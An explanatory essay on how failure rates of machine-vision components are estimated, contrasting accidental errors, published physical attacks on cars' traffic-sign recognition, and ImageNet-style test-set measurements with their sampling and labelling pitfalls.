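# Estimating how often machine vision fails by accident, compared with measuring deliberate attacks

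## Accidental failures, attacks and what a failure rate is

Machine vision software works out what is in a scene using data from cameras and similar sensors. Cars use it to brake for pedestrians, doorbells use it to announce visitors, and some schools use it to look for guns in security footage. In each of these systems, a perception component turns sensor data into statements about the scene, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead", and other components act on those statements by braking, ringing or calling a guard. The perception component is now usually a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on many example images instead of from rules written by an engineer.

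Such components make mistakes. An experiment can test whether somebody can provoke a mistake on purpose. It is much harder to find out how often mistakes happen in ordinary use, when nobody is provoking them, but a regulator or an insurer has to ask that before letting the component decide when a car brakes.

A perception component can err in three ways. It can miss a real object, as when a car's camera does not report a cyclist in dark clothes at dusk. It can report something that is not there (a false detection), as when a doorbell camera reports a visitor but only a branch is moving. Or it can put a real object in the wrong class, as when it reports a red traffic light as green. Identifying any of these errors requires the ground truth, the correct description of the scene.

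The errors differ in how much harm they can do. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) classes a red light labelled green as a safety-critical error and other mix-ups of traffic lights as performance errors. A car that stops at a green light, for example, mostly inconveniences the driver behind. The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A false detection sets off an alarm or makes the car brake hard, while a miss often leaves no evidence because the cyclist the camera failed to detect usually rides on unharmed.

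### Accidents and attacks

An accidental failure is a wrong or missing statement about the scene that nobody intended to cause. In an attack, somebody changes the scene or the sensor data to get a wrong output. The only difference is intent. When a patch on a stop sign makes a car misread it, that is an attack if a researcher put the patch there to cause the error, but an accident if a concert promoter put it there without thinking about cars. The image and the output may be identical in both cases.

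Intent changes how often a flaw causes failures. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes conventional safety software with a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the program's critical function routinely fails while it is active. If the combination comes up now and then in ordinary use, the software fails, in their words, "infrequently but not rarely". A malicious insider who knows the combination can enter it repeatedly and keep the function out of action almost continually. For the same flaw, the accident rate depends on how often the input turns up by chance, while the attack rate depends on who has access and what they want, so neither rate can be calculated from the other.

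Ladkin and Littlewood also describe assessors who examined a moderately critical program. The developer assured them that it did not depend on GPS signals, but when they switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. The test showed that the program depended on GPS, but not how often an ordinary loss of signal would stop it in service. Estimating that would require knowing how often signals drop out where the program runs.

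Attacks on perception components have the same limit, because they show only that somebody can cause an error under chosen conditions. Experimenters who alter road signs and drive production cars past them can state an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the intended error occurs, because they chose the sign, the distance and the light, and they know what the car should have read. An accident rate is how often errors occur across all the conditions the component meets in use, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Nobody chooses those conditions, and most of them go unrecorded.

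Resistance to attack does not determine the accident rate either. Zhao and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a classifier that answers "dogs" to every image. Altering an image never changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust, but it is wrong about every image that doesn't show dogs.

### The rate as a weighted sum

A trained network normally returns the same answer for the same image, but its failures can still have a probability because the sequence of inputs from its surroundings is a matter of chance. Butler and Finelli make this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. Software does not wear out as a bearing does; its faults are there from the beginning and show only when an input triggers them.

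Zhao and colleagues write this as a sum. Sort all possible scenes into m kinds. Let pᵢ be the probability that the component errs on a scene of kind i, and wᵢ the share of scenes in use that are of that kind, so that the shares add up to 1. The failure rate per scene is then

λ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Reliability engineers call the set of shares the operational profile. Some invented numbers show how the sum behaves. Take a pedestrian detector in a car, and count encounters with pedestrians:

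| Kind of scene | Share of encounters (w) | Probability of a miss (p) | Contribution (w × p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Night, dry road | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000009 |
| Night, wet road with glare | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 0.000118, or about 1 in 8,500 |

Wet nights make up 1% of encounters but account for about 85% of the misses. If the owner moves to a rainier town, where wet nights make up 3% of encounters and clear days 88%, the miss rate rises to about 1 in 3,100 with no change to the software.

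An attack result supplies a single value of p in this sum. If a patch is designed to defeat the detector and does so nine times in ten, scenes of that kind have p = 0.9. Their contribution to the accident rate is 0.9 times the share of ordinary encounters in which something equivalent turns up by chance, and the attack experiment does not measure that share. It may be practically zero for an elaborate printed pattern, and far from zero for an attack that imitates low sun or a dirty lens.

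A failure rate therefore depends on both the component and how it is used. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes in passing that, for autonomous vehicles, a list of possible scenarios is not enough without their probabilities within the operating domain (the places, weather, light and traffic for which the maker intends the system). Its worked example is the language model GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who took nine in ten questions from the easier test would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%.

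Zhao and colleagues tried to estimate every w and every p for a toy problem, with points in a square standing in for images. They divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, estimated each cell's share from the density of the data, and estimated its error probability by sampling points inside it. Even for this problem, they needed some questionable assumptions. They assumed that the data were a random sample of actual use, which they concede may not hold because developers usually collect balanced amounts of training data per class. Where a cell contained no data, they took its ground truth from a vote of the same classifier they were assessing, assuming that it beats random guessing there.

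A photograph has millions of dimensions, whereas the toy problem had two. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower limit on the number of different 1200 × 1200 images that a camera could capture. A table with a cell for each image would therefore be impossible to fill in.

The practical solution is to count failures in real use, where scenes already occur in their natural proportions. Dividing the number of failures by the exposure, meaning the amount of use, then gives a failure rate without knowing the scenes' weights. This requires a definition of failure, a count of failures, a figure for the exposure and a system that stays the same, all of which are harder to get than they sound.

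A failure rate per image can differ greatly from a failure rate per encounter, and converting one into the other is easy to get wrong. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces thirty of a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds. Missing her in one image may do no harm if the software that tracks objects from image to image bridges the gap, but missing her in all thirty may kill her. Butler and Finelli start from a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission and, at ten inputs a second, arrive at 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Their conversion treats inputs as independent, but successive video images are not, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one probably hides her in the next.

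The count of failures has to be complete. Ladkin and Littlewood's method requires perfect failure detection, including detection of failures masked by other failures. For a car, this would mean finding every pedestrian the vision system missed, even those who came to no harm. The exposure also has to include enough of the situations in which the failure could occur. A million hours on motorways include few pedestrians, so they are weak evidence about how often the system misses them. A new version of the software has new values of p, so failures counted on the old version are those of a component no longer in use.

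### What a run without failures proves

A test with no failures is the simplest case to analyse and the one a maker would most like to report. It puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not prove that the rate is zero.

Suppose the true probability of failure per trial is p and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. At 95% confidence, the convention is to rule out any p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The zero-failure bound is the highest p that survives, and one finds it by setting

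(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore put p below about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. For a component that runs continuously, the same reasoning with hours in place of trials gives e^(−λT) = 0.05, where λ is the failure rate per hour, so the upper limit on λ is about 3/T after T hours without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

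To show a failure rate below 1 in 100 million hours, the sort of rate that matters for a car, a maker needs about 300 million hours without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figure. Ten thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would take 3,000 days, a little over eight years, to reach that total, at 100,000 hours a day. The software must stay unchanged throughout. If the maker releases a new version every month, each version is driven for about 3 million hours, and a month without a failure supports a claim of no better than 1 in a million hours, which is a hundred times weaker.

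A component can also meet the claim and still fail the test. One whose true rate is exactly 1 failure in 100 million hours would fail three times on average in those eight years, and has only a 5% chance of not failing at all. To have about a three in four chance of passing, its true rate would have to be a tenth of the claimed rate. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the maker needs about 470 million hours to support the same claim.

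Aerospace engineers had the same problem with conventional software. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing over ten hours, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Judging a driverless fleet on rare events takes so much driving for the same reason, with exposure measured in miles instead of hours.

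All of this assumes that failures are independent and that their rate is constant. Independence means that the outcome of one hour has no bearing on the next hour, or on the same hour in another car. But if 10,000 cars with identical software drive into the same bank of fog, they are closer to one trial than to 10,000. Constancy means that the rate stays the same as lenses age and as the seasons and traffic change. Butler and Finelli assume a constant rate and note that the problem is harder without one, because one would then have to estimate a rate for each point in time.

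Ladkin and Littlewood also require the future mix of scenes to be identical to the recorded one, not just similar. Their example of the program with the maintenance mode shows that one input absent from the records but present in the new use is enough to make a failure-free history misleading. They apply the same standard to an imagined request, of a kind they say is common, from a client who wants an operating system approved because it has logged some 100 million hours without failure. The hours are more than enough for the level the client seeks, but Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show that future inputs will match the logged ones.

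That seems mathematically right, though no product would ever meet the condition exactly. In practice, a small mismatch may be enough to matter. In the table of invented numbers above, two extra wet nights per hundred encounters nearly tripled the rate.

Strictly, the derivation above shows only how unlikely a failure-free run would be if the rate were higher. Ladkin and Littlewood read the "95%" as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds, but a probability for the claim itself requires a prior belief about the rate. A prior that spreads belief evenly over all rates happens to give the same 3/T. On either reading, the 95% accounts only for luck in the sample, not for the chance that an assumption is false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often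 wrong".

### The rates that industry demands

The 1 in 100 million hours in the example is the maximum failure rate for the highest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a reactor vessel overheats. The standard has four levels, and an analyst chooses one based on the risk at hand and the risk that people will accept. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) compares this to a builder looking up the snow load for a roof.

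Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that the requirement takes one of two forms. A function needed no more than once a year, like a smoke alarm in a home, has a limit on dangerous failures per demand. A function needed more often, or all the time, has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The table lists the bands that Intertek reproduces from the standard, along with the failure-free record that Ladkin and Littlewood calculate for the upper edge of each band at 95% confidence.

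| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands required | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |

These limits apply to a whole safety function, from sensor to brake or valve, so a perception component would get only part of the allowed failure rate. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), accepts no claim of fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for any such system. It typically assumes that a human operator who has to respond correctly fails on one demand in ten. Goldman and Tsotsos list comparable targets of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and 10⁻⁷ per flight hour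 for an aircraft, with 10⁻⁹ for each key component.

IEC 61508 sets a reliability requirement for a safety function, but for the function's software it recommends development methods without requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves the required rate. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an apparent oddity and know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software but also states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

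The testing requirements in the demands column are much easier to meet than those in the hours column. A gun-detection camera may wait years for a real gun, but a team could stage 3,000 demands in weeks. Butler and Finelli make a similar calculation for their one-in-a-billion target. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while a system with one input a month needs 16 days. They think the second figure is optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check every answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all cases. For a camera, the difficulty is staging realistic demands. Tests using 3,000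 actors with replica pistols in a bright corridor provide evidence about bright corridors, and the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to a school only if the tests also include crowds, coats and bad light in the right proportions.

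## Altered road signs: measuring a deliberate attack

Road signs are an obvious place to attack a car's vision, because anybody can reach them without touching the car. Many cars have traffic-sign recognition, software that finds signs in the camera images and shows them on the dashboard. In about eight years, researchers went from fooling classifiers they had built themselves to fooling production cars, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

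### From a laboratory classifier to a car

In an early experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The stickers looked like vandalism to a passer-by but were meant to make a classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and the classifier made the intended error every time. They then filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the attack worked in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

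A second sticker design, made to look like graffiti, worked from 10 of the 15 positions. From one of the other five, the classifier misread the stop sign as a yield sign. This error, though perhaps dangerous, did not count because the attack success rate covers only the intended error. Counting every wrong answer would have raised the success rate from 67% to 73%.

The conditions favoured the attack. Eykholt and colleagues designed the stickers with full knowledge of the classifier, and they cropped each image by hand so that it closely matched the input the classifier was built for. With rougher, partly random crops, the average success rate on the same classifier was 70%. In a car, a detector first has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered stop signs did not fool the standard detectors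 of the time, but Eykholt and colleagues soon improved their attack so that it worked on a detector.

Production cars are also harder to attack because manufacturers keep their software secret. An attacker can design a pattern against a publicly available model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the car's model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier and described the attack as consistent in real driving. A result from one commercial system cannot show whether the attack works on others.

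### Four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on sign recognition in four recent cars, which they borrowed or rented. They presented the study in February 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. UC Irvine (2025) described it as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. Each car is from a different brand, and the study calls them C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, giving five pairs of car and sign type.

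The researchers chose three published attacks that hide a sign from the software and had already worked in physical tests on models they weren't designed against. They made two versions of each attack, each designed against a different public model. They drove each car past each altered sign three times, for a total of 90 runs across 30 combinations of car and sign. All runs were at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with a light meter used to keep conditions comparable. An attack counted as successful in a run if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it.

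| Attack, by year of publication | Transfer success in the original paper | C2, stop sign | The other four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, adapted for detectors) | 18.9% | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 |

The attacks succeeded in six of 90 runs (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates also did not indicate which attack would work on which car. The 2022 attack had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed production car, but it failed in every run. The 2018 attack had the worst record, but one of its two versions succeeded against C2 in all three runs.

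Faulty reproductions of the attacks probably do not explain the failures. No code was available for any of the three attacks, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original authors. When they repeated the original tests, two of the rebuilt attacks came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate (84.5% against 60.5%).

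Three runs per combination is still very few. By the zero-failure calculation, with successes in place of failures, three failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Pooling the 18 failed runs against C1 helps a little, putting the average success rate of the six altered signs on that car below about 15%. Wang and colleagues think that more runs would not have changed the results, since each approach gives the software several chances to see the sign and the outcome never varied. They also stopped at three because three runs with every sign took more than two hours per car, and thirty would have taken at least ten hours, by which time the light would have been completely different.

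Their claim that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 seems too generous. It counts all the cars sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four. (The fifth brand is there to disguise which four.)

### What a car keeps in memory

Wang and colleagues suspect that much of the gap between published rates and their own arises because some cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its position, a design feature the researchers had not expected. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which carries a detection over from one image to the next, typically drops it after about three seconds.

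Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because one clear detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store it. It makes it easier to plant a false sign, for the same reason. Earlier papers mostly averaged the success rate over all the images from an approach, which misses this difference. Wang and colleagues instead divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If fⱼ is the share of images in stretch j on which the attack works, the success rates for the whole approach are

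hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

planting: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an approach has five stretches and an attack works on half the images in each. Hiding a sign then succeeds on about 3% of approaches, and planting one succeeds on about 97%. Averaging over images would give 50% for both.

They recalculated the three hiding attacks in this way, using models that the attacker knew completely. The 2018 attack worked on 56.8% of images but, by the formula, would hide the sign on 6.6% of approaches. It almost always worked beyond 20 metres but worked on 10% of images between 5 and 10 metres, and because the formula multiplies the success rates along the approach, one low rate greatly reduces the result. The success rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1% for the 2019 attack and from 47.5% to 5.2% for the 2022 attack.

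Multiplying the rates is only valid if the stretches are independent, which is doubtful. If the light on a given afternoon helps the attack at 25 metres, it probably helps at 10 metres too. In the extreme case, where an attack either works for a whole approach or not at all, the hiding rate in the example would be 50% instead of 3%. The real figure is presumably between the two.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation either. C1 resisted all six altered stop signs even though it is the only one of the four cars without memory. The attacks fooled only C2, which has it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor but do not identify the others, because they could not inspect the software. They ruled out digital maps as the reason the cars still recognised the signs, because no map would show a sign just put up on a car park roof.

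The arithmetic suggests that an attack on a production car would work much better by showing the car a false sign than by hiding a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025), which shares two authors with the four-car study, reports such an attack. The researchers made pictures that are meant to pass for a logo or graffiti but that the software takes for a traffic sign. They tested two production cars from leading brands with a picture imitating a 5 km/h speed limit, and one of the cars with a second picture imitating a children-crossing sign. In each scenario they drove past ten times, with the picture in front of the car or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The false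 sign appeared in 97% of all runs.

This does not contradict the 6.67%, because hiding a sign and planting one are different tasks. But the 97% comes from tests of two cars and two kinds of sign on one sunny afternoon. Ma and colleagues also tested their pictures on publicly available models in different light. The imitation stop sign worked on 85.4% of images in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while the imitation speed limit stayed above 96% in both. They expect memory to make up for the weaker night result, but they did not test the production cars at night. In the car tests, an attack counted as a success if a symbol lit up, even if the car did not react. They checked whether a car would stop for the imitation stop sign only in a simulator, where it stopped in all ten runs.

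### Why these rates are easy to measure

The four-car study needed a few cars, a printer and a car park, and it produced a usable number within hours. Wang and colleagues knew the right answer because they had put up the sign. They could see each failure on the dashboard and repeat a trial by driving past the sign again.

High rates also take few trials to measure. If an attack succeeds in ten runs out of ten, its success rate is above 74% with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes far longer, because most of the testing produces no failures to count.

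The experimenter can also choose which result to put first. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of "up to 90%" for patches that follow the edge of a sign, from tests on several recognition models. As the best of several results, this is fair evidence of what an attack can do, but not of the average success rate over the conditions a car would meet.

The same control removes ordinary mistakes from both the numerator and the denominator of the measured rate. Eykholt and colleagues count an image only if the classifier reads the unaltered sign correctly from the same position, which sensibly avoids attributing to the stickers errors that would have happened anyway. Wang and colleagues did drive past unaltered signs, 15 times in all, and the cars displayed every one. By the same calculation as before, that puts the average rate of ordinary misses under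 those conditions below about 18%, a limit too loose to be of practical use.

### How often anyone attacks

An attack success rate applies only once somebody has put up an altered sign. To estimate the risk on the road, one has to multiply that rate by the share of signs that attackers alter. The two studies of production cars differ by a factor of about 15 in their overall success rates. Neither helps to choose between a share of one in ten thousand and one in ten million, which differ by a factor of 1,000. UC Irvine's announcement of the four-car study mentions more than 150,000 Waymo rides a week and millions of Teslas on the road, but those are counts of possible targets rather than attacks.

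Chakraborty and Chen (2024) set out to fill this gap in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*. Chen also co-wrote both studies of production cars. They define the risk of an attack as the likelihood that somebody will use it in real life, which can differ from its success rate. Their example is a laser attack that works well in experiments but needs equipment that costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street.

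They collected 56 research papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks in them into eight types. They rated each type as high, medium or low for ease of deployment, stealth and cost, converted the ratings to 1, 2/3 or 1/3, and multiplied the three numbers. Printed pictures of road objects, such as a poster of a pedestrian, scored highest, at 1. Patches like those on the stop signs scored 0.67, and camouflage over a whole vehicle scored 0.44. Lasers, projectors and sound all scored 0.04.

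The scores are plausible as a ranking, since a poster is cheaper and less conspicuous than a laser on a motorised mount. But they are not frequencies, even though Chakraborty and Chen write them as probabilities. Taken literally, a score of 1 would mean that somebody is certain to use printed pictures, with no indication of how often. Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that they chose the ratings by their own judgement, and say that finding the actual values would take a user study. The ratings are also easy to dispute. When Ma and colleagues showed people their pictures, 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life, and it is not obvious whether that deserves "high" or "medium" for stealth.

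The formula also omits a term. Chakraborty and Chen multiply the probability of an attack given its ease, the probability given its stealth and the probability given its cost, on the grounds that the three features are independent. Even if they are, both in general and among the attacks that people actually carry out, probability theory requires dividing the product by P(A)², where P(A) is the overall probability that somebody uses the attack. Nobody knows P(A), and Chakraborty and Chen's policy brief based on the report, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024), states that the risks of physical attacks "are still unknown".

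*Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) ranks threats by severity and exploitability, but this ranking also doesn't show how often attacks happen. Exploitability is a judgement of how easy an attack would be, and many crimes are rare even though they are easy to commit.

Records of real attacks would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. The 56 papers describe attacks that researchers devised. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, includes a report on altered street signs, but it is a copy of IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), a news article about the research. A lack of reported cases would not prove much, though. A driver whose dashboard fails to show a stop sign will usually stop anyway and forget about it. To identify an attack after a crash, someone would have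 to suspect the sign, examine it before a road crew cleans it, and distinguish a deliberate pattern from the graffiti it imitates.

Even a complete record would be a poor basis for a forecast, because attackers respond to what works. The 6.67% is an average over 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues chose in order to compare attacks. Somebody who wanted to hide stop signs from C2 would use one of the two versions that worked every time, not one of the four that failed. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to C2's manufacturer, and if the manufacturer repairs it, the same person may target another car or plant signs instead of hiding them. Publishing research also changes how likely an attack is. Ma and colleagues plan to release their source code and all the pictures they generated, which would help people who build defences but also make attacks easier.

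Past weather is some guide to how often glare and fog will occur, because a camera's weakness to them does not make them more common. A weakness to attacks can make attacks more common, so a long record without any gives no reliable upper bound on their future rate. After years without an attack, one person could put up fifty copies of a working pattern in a single night.

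## Photograph test sets: measuring ordinary mistakes before deployment

Developers usually measure ordinary mistakes by testing the software on photographs that they kept out of its training and counting the wrong answers. Nobody has tampered with these photographs, so the wrong answers are accidental failures. The test is quick and gives an error rate that looks exact, but whether a camera in service will err at the same rate depends on how people chose the photographs and how well they labelled them.

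The best-known test set belongs to ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to suspension bridges. Researchers test classifiers on its 50,000 validation photographs, about fifty per class. Each photograph has one label, and a classifier's top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which its first choice matches the label. AlexNet, an influential early neural network, scored 56.5%, and the best classifier of 2018 scored 82.9%. Of the ten recent models that Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the best, EVA-02, scored 91.3%, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%. (Both figures leave out photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes.)

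An error rate of 9% would be alarming in a car, but on ImageNet it can include mistakes such as confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. The overall error rate also depends on how common each kind of scene is, because it is the sum of the error probabilities for each kind, weighted by their shares of the test. ImageNet's makers gave every class about the same share, one in a thousand, so the shares don't match those on a street, where cars are far more common than vipers.

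### Repeating the recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on 10,000 new photographs than on the original test set, although the two sets were collected in the same way and should have produced similar scores. They took the new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the original instructions. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Its loss on the top-5 score, which accepts the right label among five guesses, was equivalent to about five years of progress.

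Random sampling can't explain this, because with 10,000 photographs it accounts for only about one point either way. The results also count against a second explanation, that researchers had spent years tuning classifiers to the old photographs. If that were the cause, later classifiers, which had had more tuning, should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones, but they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues concede that this check would miss a tuning effect that lowered every classifier's score by the same number of points, but they think the most likely cause is distribution shift, a difference in the mix of scenes between the two sets.

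Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate photographs and picked those that showed a given class. The researchers then built three test sets from the same pool, each with a different rule for how many workers had to pick a photograph. They removed wrong labels by hand.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's shares, class by class | 73% | −11.8 points |
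| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Scores on the three sets differ by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks tested from the years after AlexNet. The rule that best imitated the original set (71% on the same measure) also gave the score furthest from the original. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites a later estimate, from a paper by Engstrom and others on statistical bias in such replications, that the true drop is less than 3.6 points. If that is right, the old scores were less inflated than they looked. But the choice of photographs still changes the score by many times the usual error bar.

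### Photographs chosen because a model failed

ImageNet photographs tend to be clear close-ups. To get harder ones, Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a common classifier, misclassified. They limited it to 200 classes for which a mistake would be egregious, such as labeling a Persian cat as a candle.

For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and deleted the photograph if either version recognised the dragonfly in any crop or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 photographs. They then limited how many photographs could share the same wrong answer, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand. With more time, they could have picked hundreds more.

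A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of ImageNet-A right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. For a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, classifiers' labels included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Other kinds of network also did badly, though a larger one of a newer design reached 28.2%. The failures therefore come partly from weaknesses that many networks share.

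Those scores are out of date. Current classifiers can do much better on photographs that defeated an older model. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that one such model, CLIP, failed to classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested 103 classifiers on the half of that set that comes from ImageNet, and the best got 62.5% right.

A score on such a test set doesn't measure how often a classifier will fail in use. An error rate of 98% on ImageNet-A means that a classifier fails on nearly all photographs of a kind that ResNet-50 also fails on. Like an attack success rate, it gives p, the failure rate on one kind of input, without w, the share of inputs that are of that kind. With the same score on the same 7,500 photographs, such scenes would add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate if they made up one in a thousand of the scenes a camera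 records, and almost 10 points if they made up one in ten.

The researchers discarded the photographs needed to estimate how often the networks fail. Their first filter kept only photographs that both networks got wrong in every crop, and 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed it. If the website's labels were right, each network's error rate on a single crop of the dragonfly photographs must therefore have been at least 11%. That rate applies to pictures that dragonfly enthusiasts chose to upload, which would differ from those taken by a camera beside a pond.

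### Wrong labels

An error count is also accurate only if the labels are right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten well-known test sets, six of them made up of images. They used a classifier's predictions to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers, or only a sample of the items where too many were flagged. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings.

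For ImageNet, this method found 2,916 wrong labels, or 5.8%, but it left the unflagged photographs unchecked. When experts examined a sample of those for about a minute each, they rejected 16% of the labels, which put the total share of wrong labels closer to 20%. Volkov and colleagues, whose trained annotators rechecked all 50,000 photographs, put that share at about 12%.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a wrong label. The 20% includes photographs that show two classes, only one of which is in the label. Without those, the experts' figures give about 9%. Volkov and colleagues accept a label if its class is anywhere in the photograph, and they found objects of several classes in a third of the photographs. Other labels are hard to get right. One photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper" until the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed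 the label to "sidewinder", a similar American snake.

At today's error rates, a developer can live with this. EVA-02 scores 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. Label errors matter far more when the aim is to show that failures are rare. Suppose that a maker tests a component on a million images, 1% of which have wrong labels. Whenever the component gives the right answer for one of those 10,000 images, the test counts a mistake. The totals for two possible error rates are approximately

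true error rate 1 in 10,000: 10,000 + 99 = 10,099 apparent mistakes

true error rate 1 in 100,000: 10,000 + 10 = 10,010 apparent mistakes

One component is ten times as reliable as the other, but their totals differ by less than 1%. If each label independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the number of wrong labels typically varies by about 100 in either direction by chance, which is more than the difference of 89 between the totals. A larger test would reduce the effect of chance, but the maker would still have to know the share of wrong labels precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 1.009%.

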